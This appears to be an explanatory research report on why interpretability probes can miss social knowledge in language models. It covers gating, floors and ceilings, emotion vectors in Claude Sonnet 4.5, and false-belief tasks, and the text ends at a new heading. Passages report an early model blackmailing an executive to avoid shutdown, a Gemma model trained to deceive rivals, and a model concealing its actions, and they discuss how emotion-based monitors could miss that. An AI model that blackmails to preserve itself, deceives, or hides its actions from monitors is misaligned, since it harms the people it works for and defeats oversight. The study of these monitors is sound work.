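# Social knowledge that neutral probing prompts fail to evoke in neural networks

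## What a probe can show, and why it may find nothing

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a neural network's internal activity. Probes are a standard tool of interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks. Researchers have used them to look for geography, grammar and the state of a board game inside language models. They have also looked for social knowledge, meaning information that a network can compute about people (such as what they believe, feel or intend) or about itself as a participant in a conversation.

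A probe examines what a network computes while processing a particular set of test inputs. If those inputs don't require social knowledge, the network may not compute any, and the probe then finds nothing even though the same network would produce that knowledge in a different conversation. This matters most when someone wants to rely on the negative result, for example to certify that a model trained only on chess or chemistry holds little information about people.

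### Activations, positions and layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a mid-sized model. Each layer revises the numbers at every token position, using the numbers at earlier positions. These numbers are the network's activations. A single input produces a separate set of activations for each position at each layer, so a researcher has to choose which to examine.

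*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) used stories like this one. Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Once she is out of sight, the owner moves the truck to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it? In a second version, Alice watches the truck move before she leaves. The right answer depends on a social fact, whether Alice is mistaken.

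To build a probe for that fact, a researcher runs several hundred such stories through the network, records the activations *h* at one position and one layer, and labels each story "mistaken" or "not mistaken". A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, *w·h + b*, and predicts "mistaken" when the sum is positive. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*, not the network. The researcher then counts the correct predictions on stories not used in training. If half the stories fall in each class, guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. Another common score is the AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that the probe ranks a random "mistaken" story above a random "not mistaken" one. It is 0.5 at chance and 1 for a perfect ranking.

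The token position at which a probe reads activations can determine its result in advance. In most language models, the activations at a token depend only on the text up to that token. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) points out that when a test's answer options come before the passage they refer to, the activations at the options contain no information about the passage. Similarly, a probe at the words "Elm Avenue" in the opening sentence cannot reveal whether Alice ends up mistaken, because the truck has not moved yet. Sahin and colleagues measured activations at the last token of the prompt, after the question.

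The best layer to probe also depends on the information sought. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers, the components that respond to a difference between Alice's belief and the facts are mainly in layers 29 to 35, and those that retrieve the answer are in layers 36 to 46. In a small Gemma model, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found truthfulness most readable in the middle layers, and toxicity and sentiment in later ones.

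A high score shows that the activations at the chosen place carry information that correlates with the label, but the label may not describe that information correctly. The components that Sahin and colleagues found in the Alice stories also responded when a photograph showed the truck at its former address, and when a copied variable in a Python program kept its old value after the original changed. The researchers then steered the model by adding a direction to its activations. A direction computed from the photograph prompts shifted the answers to belief questions by 23.2 logits (the raw scores a model uses to pick its next word), compared with 20.9 for a direction computed from the belief stories themselves. So a probe that separates mistaken characters from informed ones may be detecting a general signal that some record is out of date. The experiment did not rule out additional mechanisms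 specific to beliefs, but it did not identify any.

A high probe score does not show that the network uses the information, but steering can provide evidence that it does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment on two small models in which probes could separately read a character's belief and the actual state of the world. Steering the models by pushing their activations along the probes' directions changed their performance on belief tasks, including tasks the probes had not been trained on.

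### Four explanations of a null result

A null result is a probe score no better than the chosen baseline. At least four different states of affairs can produce one:

1. The network's weights hold no such knowledge.
2. The weights hold the knowledge, but the network does not compute it on these inputs.
3. The network computes it, but at another position or layer, or in a form that the probe cannot read.
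4. The inputs do not determine the answer.

People who report a null result usually mean that the network lacks the information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) defends a qualified version of this reading, in which the failure of every attempted probe is strong but defeasible evidence that the information is missing. That evidence concerns the activations on the tested inputs. Concluding that the weights lack the knowledge also requires assuming that those inputs would have evoked it if it were there.

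That premise can fail, as research on spelling shows most clearly. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) placed the same word in a neutral sentence that mentioned it and in a question about one of its properties, such as its last letter or its length. They trained probes on both in 16 open models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. When the prompt included the question about length, probes at the end of the prompt beat a baseline of simple facts about the word by 0.383 in accuracy. Without the question, about 15 per cent of that advantage remained, and at the word's own tokens there was almost none. Knowledge of length therefore appears to be what this report calls context-gated, meaning that the network computes it on some inputs and not on others, with the same weights.

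When the prompt began with three worked examples, the end of the neutral sentence carried none of the last-letter signal that the question produced. Without the examples, it carried about a third. About 70 per cent of the question's effect depended on asking specifically for the last letter, while asking about another property of the same word contributed only 8 per cent. The effect grew with model size, but only in the later layers, so a neutral sentence may understate what a probe could find in a large model by more than in a small one.

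But probes could still read the last letter from the neutral sentence at the word's own tokens in all 16 models, mostly from the numbers with which the network first represents the word. The null result at the end of the sentence was therefore partly due to probing the wrong position. Some knowledge can also be read without a question. The first letter kept most of its signal without one, and *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) describes cases in which a linear probe can obtain a model's answer to a query from the context alone, such as the tense of a sentence about watching a movie yesterday. Researchers need to test case by case whether a piece of social knowledge behaves like a word's first letter or like its length.

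The best token position for a probe can also depend on the judgement being probed. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained probes for judgements about a person's intention, obligation and similar matters at the last token of the prompt and just before the model gives its verdict. Average accuracy was 73.8 per cent at the earlier position and 71.1 per cent at the later one. In Qwen3-8B, however, probes at the later position were better at predicting judgements of whether the person acted voluntarily, foresaw the outcome and could control it.

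A probe can look in the right place and still fail because of how the information is encoded. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, point to superposition, in which a network packs more concepts into its activations than the activations have dimensions. Even if each concept contributes along its own straight line, a linear probe may be unable to recover it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested progressively stronger decoders on 72 combinations of model and task. Reading the activations through the model's own output layer worked in 61 of them, an adjusted version of that method worked in one more, a small nonlinear network worked in another five, and no decoder worked in the remaining five. Stronger probes do not always help. In *PoolBench* (2026), a comparison across three models, the hardest concepts stayed near chance for both linear and nonlinear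 probes.

A probe can also learn the wrong thing during fitting. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, set up a game in which a model learns a secret bit, a 0 or a 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those conversations may learn either one. In a Gemma model that had learned in training to deceive rivals every time, such a probe scored an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which is an almost perfect ranking in reverse order (chance is 0.5). A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the true bit could be read from them. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the cause of the improvement.

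The remaining possibility is that the input does not determine the answer. If a story never indicates whether Alice saw the truck move or heard about it, neither a reader nor a network can work out whether she is mistaken. A researcher can check for this without examining the network's internals.

### A toy model of gating

A small calculation shows how completely gating can hide knowledge that is really there. Suppose that the activations on each input are

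*h = u + g·z·v*

Here *z* is a social fact, equal to +1 or −1 equally often, and *v* is the fixed direction along which the network encodes it. Everything else in the activations is *u*, which is independent of *z*. The gate *g* equals 1 on a share *p* of the inputs and 0 on the rest, independently of *z*.

Where the gate is open, the best possible probe reads *z* from the component along *v* and is right every time. Where the gate is closed, *h* is just *u*, which carries no information about *z*, and the probe is right half the time. The best accuracy overall is therefore

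*p·1 + (1 − p)·½ = ½ + p/2*

If the gate opens on 2 per cent of a neutral test set, the limit on probe accuracy is 0.51. With 400 test items, the standard error of an accuracy near one half is 0.025, so the limit is less than half a standard error above chance, and the experiment cannot distinguish it from chance. Adding neutral items reduces the standard error but does not raise the limit. Detecting the difference four times out of five at the usual 5 per cent significance level would take about 15,500 items, and most readers would consider an accuracy of 51 per cent negligible. A more powerful probe does not help, because the limit applies to any function of *h*. Changing the inputs so that half of them open the gate raises the limit to 0.75, which is ten standard errors above chance with 400 items.

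Real probes will usually do worse than the limit because they also have to find *v*, and only 20 of 1,000 neutral training items would carry any trace of it. Fitting the probe on inputs that open the gate, then applying it to the neutral set, avoids this difficulty. This doesn't raise the limit on accuracy, but the eight open-gate items among the 400 may now stand out with extreme scores, provided that *u* varies little along *v*. Guessing would classify all eight correctly only once in 256 times. The whole distribution of scores is therefore worth examining, not only the average.

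The closest published counterpart comes from research on demographic bias. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, considered test sets in which only a share α of the texts carries a marker such as "man" or "woman". They proved that the best achievable AUC is

α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where *s* is the distance between the two groups of activations, in units of their spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the groups are far apart this reduces to ½ + α(2 − α)/2. The short form has an intuitive reading: the probe ranks a pair of texts correctly if at least one of them carries a marker, and otherwise it tosses a coin. Under the assumptions of the proof, the cap binds nonlinear probes as well.

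The table puts the short form next to the toy model, taking α and *p* as the same share.

| Share of inputs with a signal | Best accuracy | Standard errors above chance, 400 items | Best AUC, groups far apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | 6 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 10 | 0.88 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 20 | 1.00 |

Hai and Li tested the law on six language models and four attributes (gender, race, religion and age). When every text carried a marker, all 24 combinations scored 1.000. When only 30 per cent of the texts did, the same models scored between 0.67 and 0.73, somewhat below the predicted maximum of about 0.755. Hai and Li also calculated the smallest share of marked texts that an audit can detect, which is 5 or 6 per cent with 300 items and well-separated groups. Below that, they recommend reporting the audit as underpowered rather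 than the model as unbiased.

In their experiments, the text determines whether there is anything for a probe to find, and a sentence without a marker contains nothing. In the toy model, the story determines whether Alice is mistaken, but the network does not compute this. The probe scores are alike in both cases, so telling them apart requires establishing what information the inputs contain.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

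Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a way to do this. The floor is what a declared set of simple inputs already predicts, for instance a count of the words in the story. The ceiling is what the full input could predict for an ideal reader. The gap between them is the headroom, the range in which a probe can show that the network computes something beyond the simple inputs. A raw score then translates into a recovered share:

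(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A raw score can be badly misleading without these two reference points. Garg trained small networks on meta-analysis, a statistical task where both can be calculated exactly. Each example is a set of studies that estimate roughly the same effect. Every study reports its estimate and its sampling variance, which is the noise due to its limited size. The true effects also differ somewhat from study to study, and the size of these differences, called the heterogeneity, is hidden. To produce the overall estimate that training rewards most, a network has to infer the heterogeneity so that it can weight the studies properly. Garg probed the networks for the heterogeneity and for the total precision of the studies, which depends on it.

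Garg then shifted the data so that sampling noise dominated, and prediction errors rose by a factor of 12 to 15. In the largest network, the probe score (the share of variance explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40 for total precision and from 0.64 to 0.34 for heterogeneity. The ceilings also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47 for precision and from 0.76 to 0.40 for heterogeneity, because noisier studies reveal less about how much the true effects differ. The floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09 for precision and stayed at zero for heterogeneity. The recovered share therefore changed little, from 0.78 to 0.82 for precision and from 0.84 to 0.85 for heterogeneity. The network was still extracting about as large a share of the available information as before, so the lower scores don't show that its representation had broken down.

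Headroom can vanish because the ceiling falls or because the floor rises. In the meta-analysis, it was mostly the ceiling that fell. The ceiling also falls in belief stories that leave out what the character saw. The floor rises if, for example, every character who leaves the room in a set of stories comes back mistaken. A classifier that spots the word "leaves" will then match any probe, and the probe can no longer show that the network keeps track of beliefs.

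Some published probes do not clearly beat a floor computed without using the network. Earlier work trained a network on move sequences from the board game Othello and probed it for the state of the board. Garg computed a floor from a record of who placed which disc, without simulating the flips that change a disc's colour. This floor had an accuracy of 0.80, while the linear probe for black, white and empty squares reached 0.74. A later study instead probed for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, and a linear probe reached 0.99, recovering 92 per cent of the headroom above the floor. Garg's reanalysis also found that the text of a conversation alone predicts a chatbot user's age or education about as well as probes do.

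In the toy model, suppose that the stories fully determine *z* and that their vocabulary gives nothing away, so the floor is ½ and the ceiling is 1. A probe at its limit of ½ + *p*/2 then has a recovered share of exactly *p*, the share of inputs on which the network computes the fact. If the recovered share is near zero and the headroom is wide, inputs that do not determine the answer cannot be the explanation. The knowledge may be missing, the gate may be closed, or the probe may be applied in the wrong place. If the headroom is narrow, a null result is uninformative whatever its cause.

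Nobody knows the ceiling exactly for ordinary text. Garg set it to 1 for most of the published language-model probes, and this can only make the recovered share look smaller. Estimating the ceiling too low makes the share look larger.

### Evoking knowledge and supplying it

When neutral prompts fail to evoke knowledge, researchers can choose prompts that do, but those prompts may supply the answer. A prompt evokes knowledge when the network has to compute the fact from the prompt and its own weights, as with "Alice was out of sight when the truck moved; where will she look?" A prompt supplies knowledge when it states the fact or gives it away through its wording, as in "Alice wrongly believes that the truck is on Elm Avenue". A probe may succeed on the second prompt just by detecting the word "wrongly" in the activations.

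In the main experiments of Jayabahu, the prompt stated the secret bit outright. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation could read the stated bit perfectly from the fourth layer of the Gemma model onwards. In a variant where the model had to infer the bit, the same kind of probe stayed at chance through layer 16. When a probe can read information only from later layers, this suggests that the network worked it out but doesn't prove it.

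A text-only baseline gives a more direct check. The researcher trains a classifier on the words of the prompt alone and tests whether the probe does better. *Structured but Silent* (2026) ran this test on 220 queries deliberately worded to point away from the correct label, which concerned the capabilities a query calls for. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B got 79 per cent of the targeted labels right, while three text-only classifiers, including one built on sentence embeddings, got about 62 per cent. This suggests that the probes detected more than those classifiers could get from the wording.

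The baseline has to cover the shortcuts in the test set, which are easy to introduce by accident. Acharya and colleagues originally balanced their letter-counting items by the correct count. A letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word, so word length partly predicted the answer, and the probes beat the word-only floor in only 2 of the 16 models. Matching for length was not enough, because the letter in question and the number of repeated letters were also informative. After a redesign removed all of these cues, the probes beat the floor in 14 models.

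A second control uses an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights. Any network passes some of its input along, and a probe can find that input even if training has taught the network nothing. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) probed a model that designs molecules and could easily read chemical properties from its activations. They could read every property about as well from a random network of the same design, with a difference within 0.005 for drug-likeness. This should be expected in theory, because almost any smooth quantity can be read linearly from a sufficiently rich set of random features. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) start from this mathematical result in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*. In their simulation, a probe recovered two hidden variables almost perfectly from random networks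 only about 100 units wide.

The text-only baseline identifies answers that can be found from the prompt's words alone, while the untrained network identifies answers that any network with the same architecture would carry forward from the input, including some that a word count misses. If the prompt does not state the fact and the trained network beats both controls, training has very probably contributed something. A null result from the same network on neutral prompts is then a false negative about what the network can do. It may still correctly describe what the network computes when nothing calls for the knowledge, which may be what matters to someone monitoring a model in ordinary use.

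The text-only baseline should be too simple to make the inference being tested. A capable language model, given the story about Alice as plain text, will infer that she is mistaken, so no probe of any network could outperform it. The researcher should choose the baseline before seeing the probe scores.

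## Characters' emotions when the conversation is about something else

A character in a story who has just lost a job may spend the next page discussing a recipe. A language model that reads the page could compute the character's distress at every token, or only at tokens where the distress affects what comes next. In the second case, a probe at the words about the recipe will detect little, even though the model can still say how the character feels if asked. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, looked for both kinds of representation in the company's chatbot model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found good evidence that the model computes emotions where they are relevant. Their probe for lasting emotional states scored well above chance, but they did not trust the result.

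### Making the emotion vectors

The researchers started from 171 emotion words. For each one, they had Sonnet 4.5 write 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, for a total of 205,200 stories. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories convey the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensations, speech and thoughts. In one story about fear, a scientist who expects a rival to allege theft cannot click on the invitation to a video call.

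The researchers then ran the stories through the model. For each story they averaged the activations over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Let *m(e)* be the average over all stories about emotion *e*, and let *m* be the average across the emotions. The first version of the emotion vector is

*v(e) = m(e) − m*

Every emotion appears with the same 100 topics, so the subtraction removes most of the topics' effect and leaves mainly the effect of the emotion.

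Influences unrelated to emotion still affected some of the vectors. To reduce them, the researchers generated neutral dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, with instructions that ruled out even pleasantries such as "Great question!" They calculated the directions along which activations vary most across these dialogues (the principal components), took enough of them to account for half of the variance, and removed them from every emotion vector:

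*v′(e) = v(e) − UUᵀv(e)*

The columns of *U* are the removed directions. The resulting vector works as a linear probe, and its score at a token is the projection of the token's activations onto that vector. Most of the experiments use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The last step assumes that directions which vary in neutral text carry nothing important about emotion. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, tested a similar step on eight emotions in two small Qwen models. It improved emotion recognition but did not consistently help predict whether a text was positive or negative, and they warn that it may discard relevant information. In Sonnet 4.5 the step seems to matter little, since Sofroniew and colleagues report the same qualitative findings without it.

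The method also works outside the Claude family. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) extracted the vectors from Gemma 2 27B, a model without chatbot training, using 205,200 new stories written by Sonnet 4.5. In a hand check of 300 stories, 298 clearly conveyed the intended emotion. The main axis of variation among the vectors again ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. Its correlation with human ratings of pleasantness was 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Sonnet 4.5.

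Steering suggests that Sonnet 4.5 uses these directions. In one test scenario, an AI assistant learns from company emails that it will soon be shut down and the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5 per cent of the typical size of the activations raised the rate to 72 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero.

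### Emotions that matter for the next words

One experiment used a message from a user who feels great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers. The user expresses only relief in both versions, so the vector follows the model's assessment of the situation, which can differ from what the speaker feels.

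*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) goes further and suggests that a model might represent situations, such as an agent running out of options or someone watching. Because people describe such situations in emotional language, vectors made from emotional stories would pick up part of this structure. The blackmail result fits either reading, since "desperate" could describe a feeling or a predicament. The question of where in a text the model computes the information is the same under both readings.

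Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotion scores at two positions in a conversation: the punctuation that ends the user's message, and the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply. They wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from that of a suitable reply. The scores at the two positions were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.11). The scores at the colon predicted the emotional tone of the reply's first 20 tokens with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the scores at the end of the user's message. Other vectors are similarly selective. For example, the "surprised" vector rises when the model detects, in its written reasoning, that a promised attachment is missing.

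Hollowell's replication shows how easily the choice of position and scoring rule can produce a null result. He applied the Gemma vectors to 12 short messages that imply an emotion without naming it, and measured at the last token of the user's message, the weaker of the two positions in the original study. The intended emotion ranked first for none of them. Each vector had its own baseline, high for some emotions and low for others, regardless of the message. After he subtracted these baselines, the intended emotion was among the top 15 for all 12 messages. He introduced the correction only after the first test had failed, so he treats the second result as a clue rather than a finding.

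The clearest evidence on characters comes from 16 short texts that give two people different emotions and then mention both people again in a further statement. A text of this form might read, "Anna is calm but Ben is furious. The taxi dropped him off before her." At "calm" and "furious", the vectors for those emotions are active from the early layers on, because the words name the emotions. At "him", the vector for Ben's emotion is low in the early layers and rises in the later ones, while the vector for Anna's emotion stays low. At "her", the pattern is reversed.

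Attention, which moves information between tokens, makes this possible. The model computes two sets of numbers, a key and a value, from the activations at each position. At a later position, it computes a query, compares it with the earlier keys, and adds in the values whose keys match well. The model can therefore retrieve Ben's anger from the first sentence when it reaches "him", without carrying the anger through the words in between. A probe at "taxi" could miss the anger even if a probe at "him", two words later, detects it.

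However, the experiment is small, and its texts name each emotion, so the model only had to look up who felt what. Nobody has repeated it on Gemma yet, because Hollowell did not store the quantities this analysis needs.

Some of the emotional context also persists between relevant tokens. In another experiment, a user says that a ten-year marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, and then describes an anniversary party in identical words. The model's representations of the party barely differ between the two versions in the early layers. In the later layers, the difference peaks at the word "throwing", continues at a low level through the rest of the description, and is large again at the colon before the reply, where the model has to prepare either congratulations or something more careful. A sensitive enough probe might therefore find traces of an emotion at neutral words,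 although its score there would understate what the model can compute a few tokens later.

### A probe for lasting emotions

The story vectors come from text in which the emotion shapes nearly every sentence, so they may be unsuited to finding an emotion that a character has but does not show. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore built a second probe. They generated dialogues in which a preamble describes how one character feels, and varied how this feeling relates to what the character then says. They recorded activations during that character's turns, combined the data from five conditions, and trained a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) to identify which of 15 emotions the preamble had described. Random guessing would be right 6.7 per cent of the time. The table gives the accuracy on the tenth of the data held out for testing.

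| Condition | Emotion in the character's words | Accuracy | Recovered share above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturally expressed | The character's own | 0.713 | 0.69 |
| Hidden | A different one, on display | 0.760 | 0.74 |
| Unexpressed, neutral topic | None | 0.386 | 0.34 |
| Unexpressed, writing a story | That of the story's characters | 0.760 | 0.74 |
| Unexpressed, discussing others | That of another person | 0.826 | 0.81 |

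The last column uses the previous section's formula for the recovered share, with chance as the floor and 1 as the ceiling. A ceiling of 1 is appropriate if the input contains the answer. It very probably did, because the prompts in the appendix for all five conditions ask for an opening scenario that states the character's real emotion, followed by the dialogue or story. In the hidden condition, for example, one scenario describes Cameron as desperate after missing a promotion, while in the dialogue Cameron calmly tells a colleague that these things work out.

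The score on neutral topics suggests that this preamble stayed in the input when the researchers recorded the activations. For that condition, they used existing, emotionally neutral dialogues and generated only the scenario in the preamble. The dialogues alone would give no clue to the emotion, so the score of 0.386, almost six times chance, must come from the preamble, unless particular dialogues happened to go with particular emotions.

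None of the five conditions therefore required the model to infer how the character felt. A program that searched the preamble for the emotion word would identify most of the emotions. Because the prompt supplied this knowledge, the probe tests only whether the stated emotion is still readable at the tokens of the character's own turns.

On neutral topics, much less of the characters' emotions was readable. As in the earlier toy model, an average recovered share of 0.34 could mean that the emotion was perfectly readable on about a third of the test items and absent from the rest, or that it was weakly readable on all of them.

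The gap between the neutral topics and the other conditions may come partly from the wording of the texts, as well as from the effect of context on the model. In the other four conditions, a language model wrote the dialogue or story after being told the character's real emotion, and traces of that emotion may remain in the wording even where the instructions called for full concealment. In the hidden condition, the displayed emotion always differs from the real one, so knowing it only reduces the candidates from 15 to 14. But a desperate person's calm may be worded differently from an angry person's. A text-only classifier trained on the dialogues without their preambles would show how well the wording predicts the real emotion.

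The probe did worse on naturally expressed emotions than on hidden ones, which is odd because an observer would find the expressed ones easier. Training on the combined data may be the reason. In most of the conditions, an emotion conspicuous in the character's words is not the character's own. A classifier trained on all of them may learn to treat a displayed emotion as evidence that the character doesn't feel it, which would lower its accuracy when the displayed emotion is the right answer.

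### Retrieval, nonlinear coding or overfitting

Sofroniew and colleagues did not take these scores as evidence of a lasting state. When they ran the probe over a large collection of natural documents, its activity was very weak overall, and the passages where it was most active had little discernible emotional content. They suspected that the probe had overfitted to peculiarities of the generated dialogues. The held-out test could not have revealed this, because its dialogues came from the same prompts and would share those peculiarities.

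Odd top passages alone are weak evidence against a probe. When Hollowell ran the Gemma story vectors over 47,274 documents, 52.6 per cent of them peaked on a numeral, a punctuation mark, white space or a function word. A patent for a combustion engine was among the top documents for both "desperate" and "surprised". Yet the text around the peaks mostly suited the emotion, and all 171 vectors were clearly more active on their own stories than on ordinary text, by a median of 2.08 standard deviations. The probe for lasting states did badly on both measures.

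Such a probe is also hard to judge by its top passages. If it worked perfectly, it would be active when a grieving character discusses a recipe, but a short excerpt would show no discernible emotion. A reader would have to check the earlier text to find out whether the probe was right. The probe's weak activity is therefore better evidence than the content of the passages. Even so, natural documents seldom open with a statement of someone's feelings followed by a conversation about something else, so they may rarely require the information that the probe learned to read.

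Sofroniew and colleagues suggest two ways they could have missed a lasting, character-specific state, if one exists. The model may store it in the keys and values of earlier tokens and retrieve it when needed, or it may encode it nonlinearly.

Retrieval is the best-supported explanation. The experiment with two people shows that the model does it, and attention makes it largely unnecessary to keep a copy of each character's mood at every token. If this explanation is right, the information is in the activations, but at other positions, such as the words of the preamble that state the emotion. Retrieval is also consistent with the intermediate score on neutral topics, since the model may attend to the preamble at some of the character's words and not at others.

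Nonlinear coding remains possible, but no direct evidence supports it. Suppose that two numbers in the activations have the same sign when a character is angry and opposite signs when the character is calm, and that each is positive half the time in both states. The averages of the two states are then identical, so a logistic regression cannot tell the states apart, although multiplying the two numbers would. Hollowell cites measurements on two other open models, in which emotions deviated only slightly from a linear arrangement. Those measurements concern how emotions relate to one another, and a model could still use a complicated code for which character has which emotion.

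The probe could be overfitting to irrelevant features of the generated dialogues even if the model retrieves emotions when it needs them. Two experiments would help separate these explanations. The first is to train the probe on four of the conditions and test it on the fifth, which would show whether it found anything common to all of them. The second is to block attention from the dialogue to the preamble. If the model retrieves the emotion when needed, it should still correctly answer a later question about the character's feelings, as long as the question can attend to the preamble.

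The hidden-emotion data also contained a signal that could have raised the score without any lasting state. The researchers calculated vectors for characters' concealed emotions from similar dialogues, using the same averaging method as for the stories. In natural documents, these vectors were active where the context implied an emotion that the speaker did not express. The vector for concealed anger was active when people said they were not angry, and the vector for concealed desperation was active on "No no no, it's just family stuff".

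Steering supported this interpretation. In one test, David is afraid because Jack has threatened to kill him over a $30,000 debt, and a friend asks whether she can help. When the researchers added the vector for concealed fear, David replied that he was not afraid of anything. When they subtracted the ordinary "afraid" vector, he thanked her for asking and explained the threat. Sofroniew and colleagues call the new directions emotion deflection vectors. A probe that detects deflection can identify Cameron's hidden desperation from the way Cameron avoids the subject, but there would be much less evidence for it to detect once the conversation turned to something neutral.

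### The present speaker and the other speaker

Participants in a conversation often feel different emotions. To study these separately, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and randomly assigned each speaker an emotion. They then calculated four vectors for every emotion, one for each combination of whose turn the activations came from and whose emotion they used to group the activations.

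The vector for the human's emotion during the human's turns was very similar to the one for the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turns. The two vectors for the emotion of the person not speaking were also very similar to each other. But the vectors for the current speaker were nearly orthogonal to those for the other speaker, so activity along one adds almost nothing to the score of the other. The pattern was the same when generic characters replaced the human and the assistant. The model therefore seems to organise emotions by who is speaking, and the researchers found no directions reserved for the human or the assistant.

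The right angle shows that the model uses largely unrelated directions for "I am angry" and "the other person is angry". If the model had marked anger in the same way whoever was angry, the same dialogues would have yielded two nearly parallel vectors, so the random assignment alone does not explain the result. The right angle does not require an elaborate mechanism, because unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal in any space with thousands of dimensions. In Gemma 2 27B, where the activations at each token have 4,608 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.015, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle.

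The study did not test why the model uses separate directions for each speaker, but one possible reason is that it has to track both speakers' emotions to predict a conversation. When it writes a calm assistant's reply to a frightened user, it needs to represent both the user's fear and the assistant's calm. If it used the same directions for both speakers, the activations would contain fear and calm but not show who felt which. With separate directions, later layers can read either emotion without interference from the other.

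The two emotions also affect the next words differently. The researchers steered the model after the bare greeting "Hi, Claude." With the present-speaker vector for "afraid", the model's reply sounded frightened, while with the other-speaker vector it began by reassuring the user, "Hello. You're safe." The other-speaker vector for anger was closest to the present-speaker vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosine similarities between 0.33 and 0.36, so it may include part of the present speaker's expected reaction. Not every reply made sense, as when the other-speaker vector for "surprised" led the model to welcome the user to a luxury car dealership. Some of the pairings may also reflect the habits of Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the dialogues.

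The original story vectors resemble the present-speaker vectors much more than the other-speaker ones. A search that uses only story vectors would therefore miss much of what the model computes about the person who is not speaking. Let *s* be the direction for a frightened present speaker and *o* the direction for a frightened other speaker, both of length 1, and suppose that the activations at some token of the assistant's reply are

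*h = a·s + b·o*

The score along *s* is *a* + *b* cos θ, where *a* is the strength of the present speaker's emotion, *b* is the strength of the other speaker's emotion, and θ is the angle between the two directions. If θ is close to 90 degrees, the score is close to *a*, however large *b* is. When a calm assistant answers a terrified user, *a* is near zero and *b* may be large. The "afraid" story vector then gives a score near zero during the reply, even though the model represents the user's fear at the same token. The same vector would probably have detected the fear in the user's own message, where the user is the present speaker.

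Broadening the search to all 171 story vectors would not reliably fix this. During a reply to an angry user, the "sorry" and "guilty" vectors might show some activity because they overlap with the direction for another person's anger. An analyst could easily mistake that activity for the assistant's own guilt.

Deflected emotions pose a similar problem. When users called the model useless or threatened to have it shut down, it replied calmly. During the reply, the story vector for anger stayed inactive, but the deflection vector for anger became active. When the researchers removed the main directions of the story vectors from each deflection vector, about 80 per cent of its length remained, so a search based on stories would miss most of its activity. This matters because Sofroniew and colleagues propose using emotion probes to monitor deployed models and trigger extra scrutiny when desperation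 or anger is high.

Peiris points out more generally that emotion probes cannot detect any part of the activations orthogonal to all 171 story vectors, and that nobody knows how much of what drives a model's behaviour lies there. She suggests a test on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's safety report on that model describes episodes in which the model concealed its actions, such as one where it wrote code that erased itself. Anthropic analysed these episodes with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features of which only a few are active at once, and found active features for concealment and strategic manipulation. The report gives no emotion-probe results for the same episodes. If the emotion probes were flat there while the concealment features were strongly active, a monitor based on emotions would miss the behaviour it was meant to catch.

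## Characters' beliefs, before and after a question about them

A false-belief task tests whether someone can keep track of another person's belief when it no longer matches the facts. Psychologists devised such tasks for young children, and researchers now use them to test language models for theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. The story of Alice and the food truck is one example. Another comes from BigToM, a collection of test stories that GPT-4 wrote from templates. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. While she is busy, a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees this in one version and misses it in the other. The task is to say what she thinks the pitcher contains.

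A model that correctly answers "oat milk" for the second version may have computed Noor's belief while reading about the swap, or it may have stored the events and computed the belief only when it reached the question. The answer is the same either way, but a probe applied to the story alone would find the belief only in the first case. Models seem to retrieve a character's emotion when the text mentions that character again, which suggests that they may also compute beliefs only when a question requires them.

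### A probe for Noor's belief

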